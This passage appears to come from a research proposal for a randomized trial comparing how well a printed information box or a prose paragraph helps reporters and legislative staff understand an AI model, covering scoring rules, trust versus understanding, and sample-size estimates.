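The list needs both kinds of question, because if every right answer were "can't tell", a format that merely made people doubtful would look like a success. People who see only the summary sentence can't know most of the answers, and it would be unfair to mark them down for saying so. The main measure should therefore be the share of answers that are definite and wrong, followed by the share that are right. The researchers should publish the scoring rules in advance, because the choice of rule greatly changed the results in the dispute over natural frequencies.

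Reporters should also write a headline and two sentences about the model. Raters who don't know which version each reporter saw would count the false statements. This is closer to a reporter's job than a quiz is, and it would show whether reporters keep the caveats when they write. A second round a month later, with half the participants allowed to reread their description, would show whether people need to keep it at hand.

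*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that existing rules for reporting trials assume a treatment that stays the same, while AI systems change quickly. A printed box avoids that problem because it stays the same. The guidelines also say that standard measures such as accuracy may be a poor guide to outcomes such as trust. Researchers should measure trust separately from understanding, since a reader can trust a figure more without understanding it better.

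The trial would need about 390 people for each version, or nearly 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 60% to 50%, counting one answer per person. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public but hard to recruit that many legislative staff. With about 60 people per version, the trial could reliably detect only a much larger change, of around 25 percentage points.

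If the paragraph worked as well as the box, developers could add the missing facts to their summaries instead. If the box increased trust but readers gave just as many wrong answers, developers would be better off without it.
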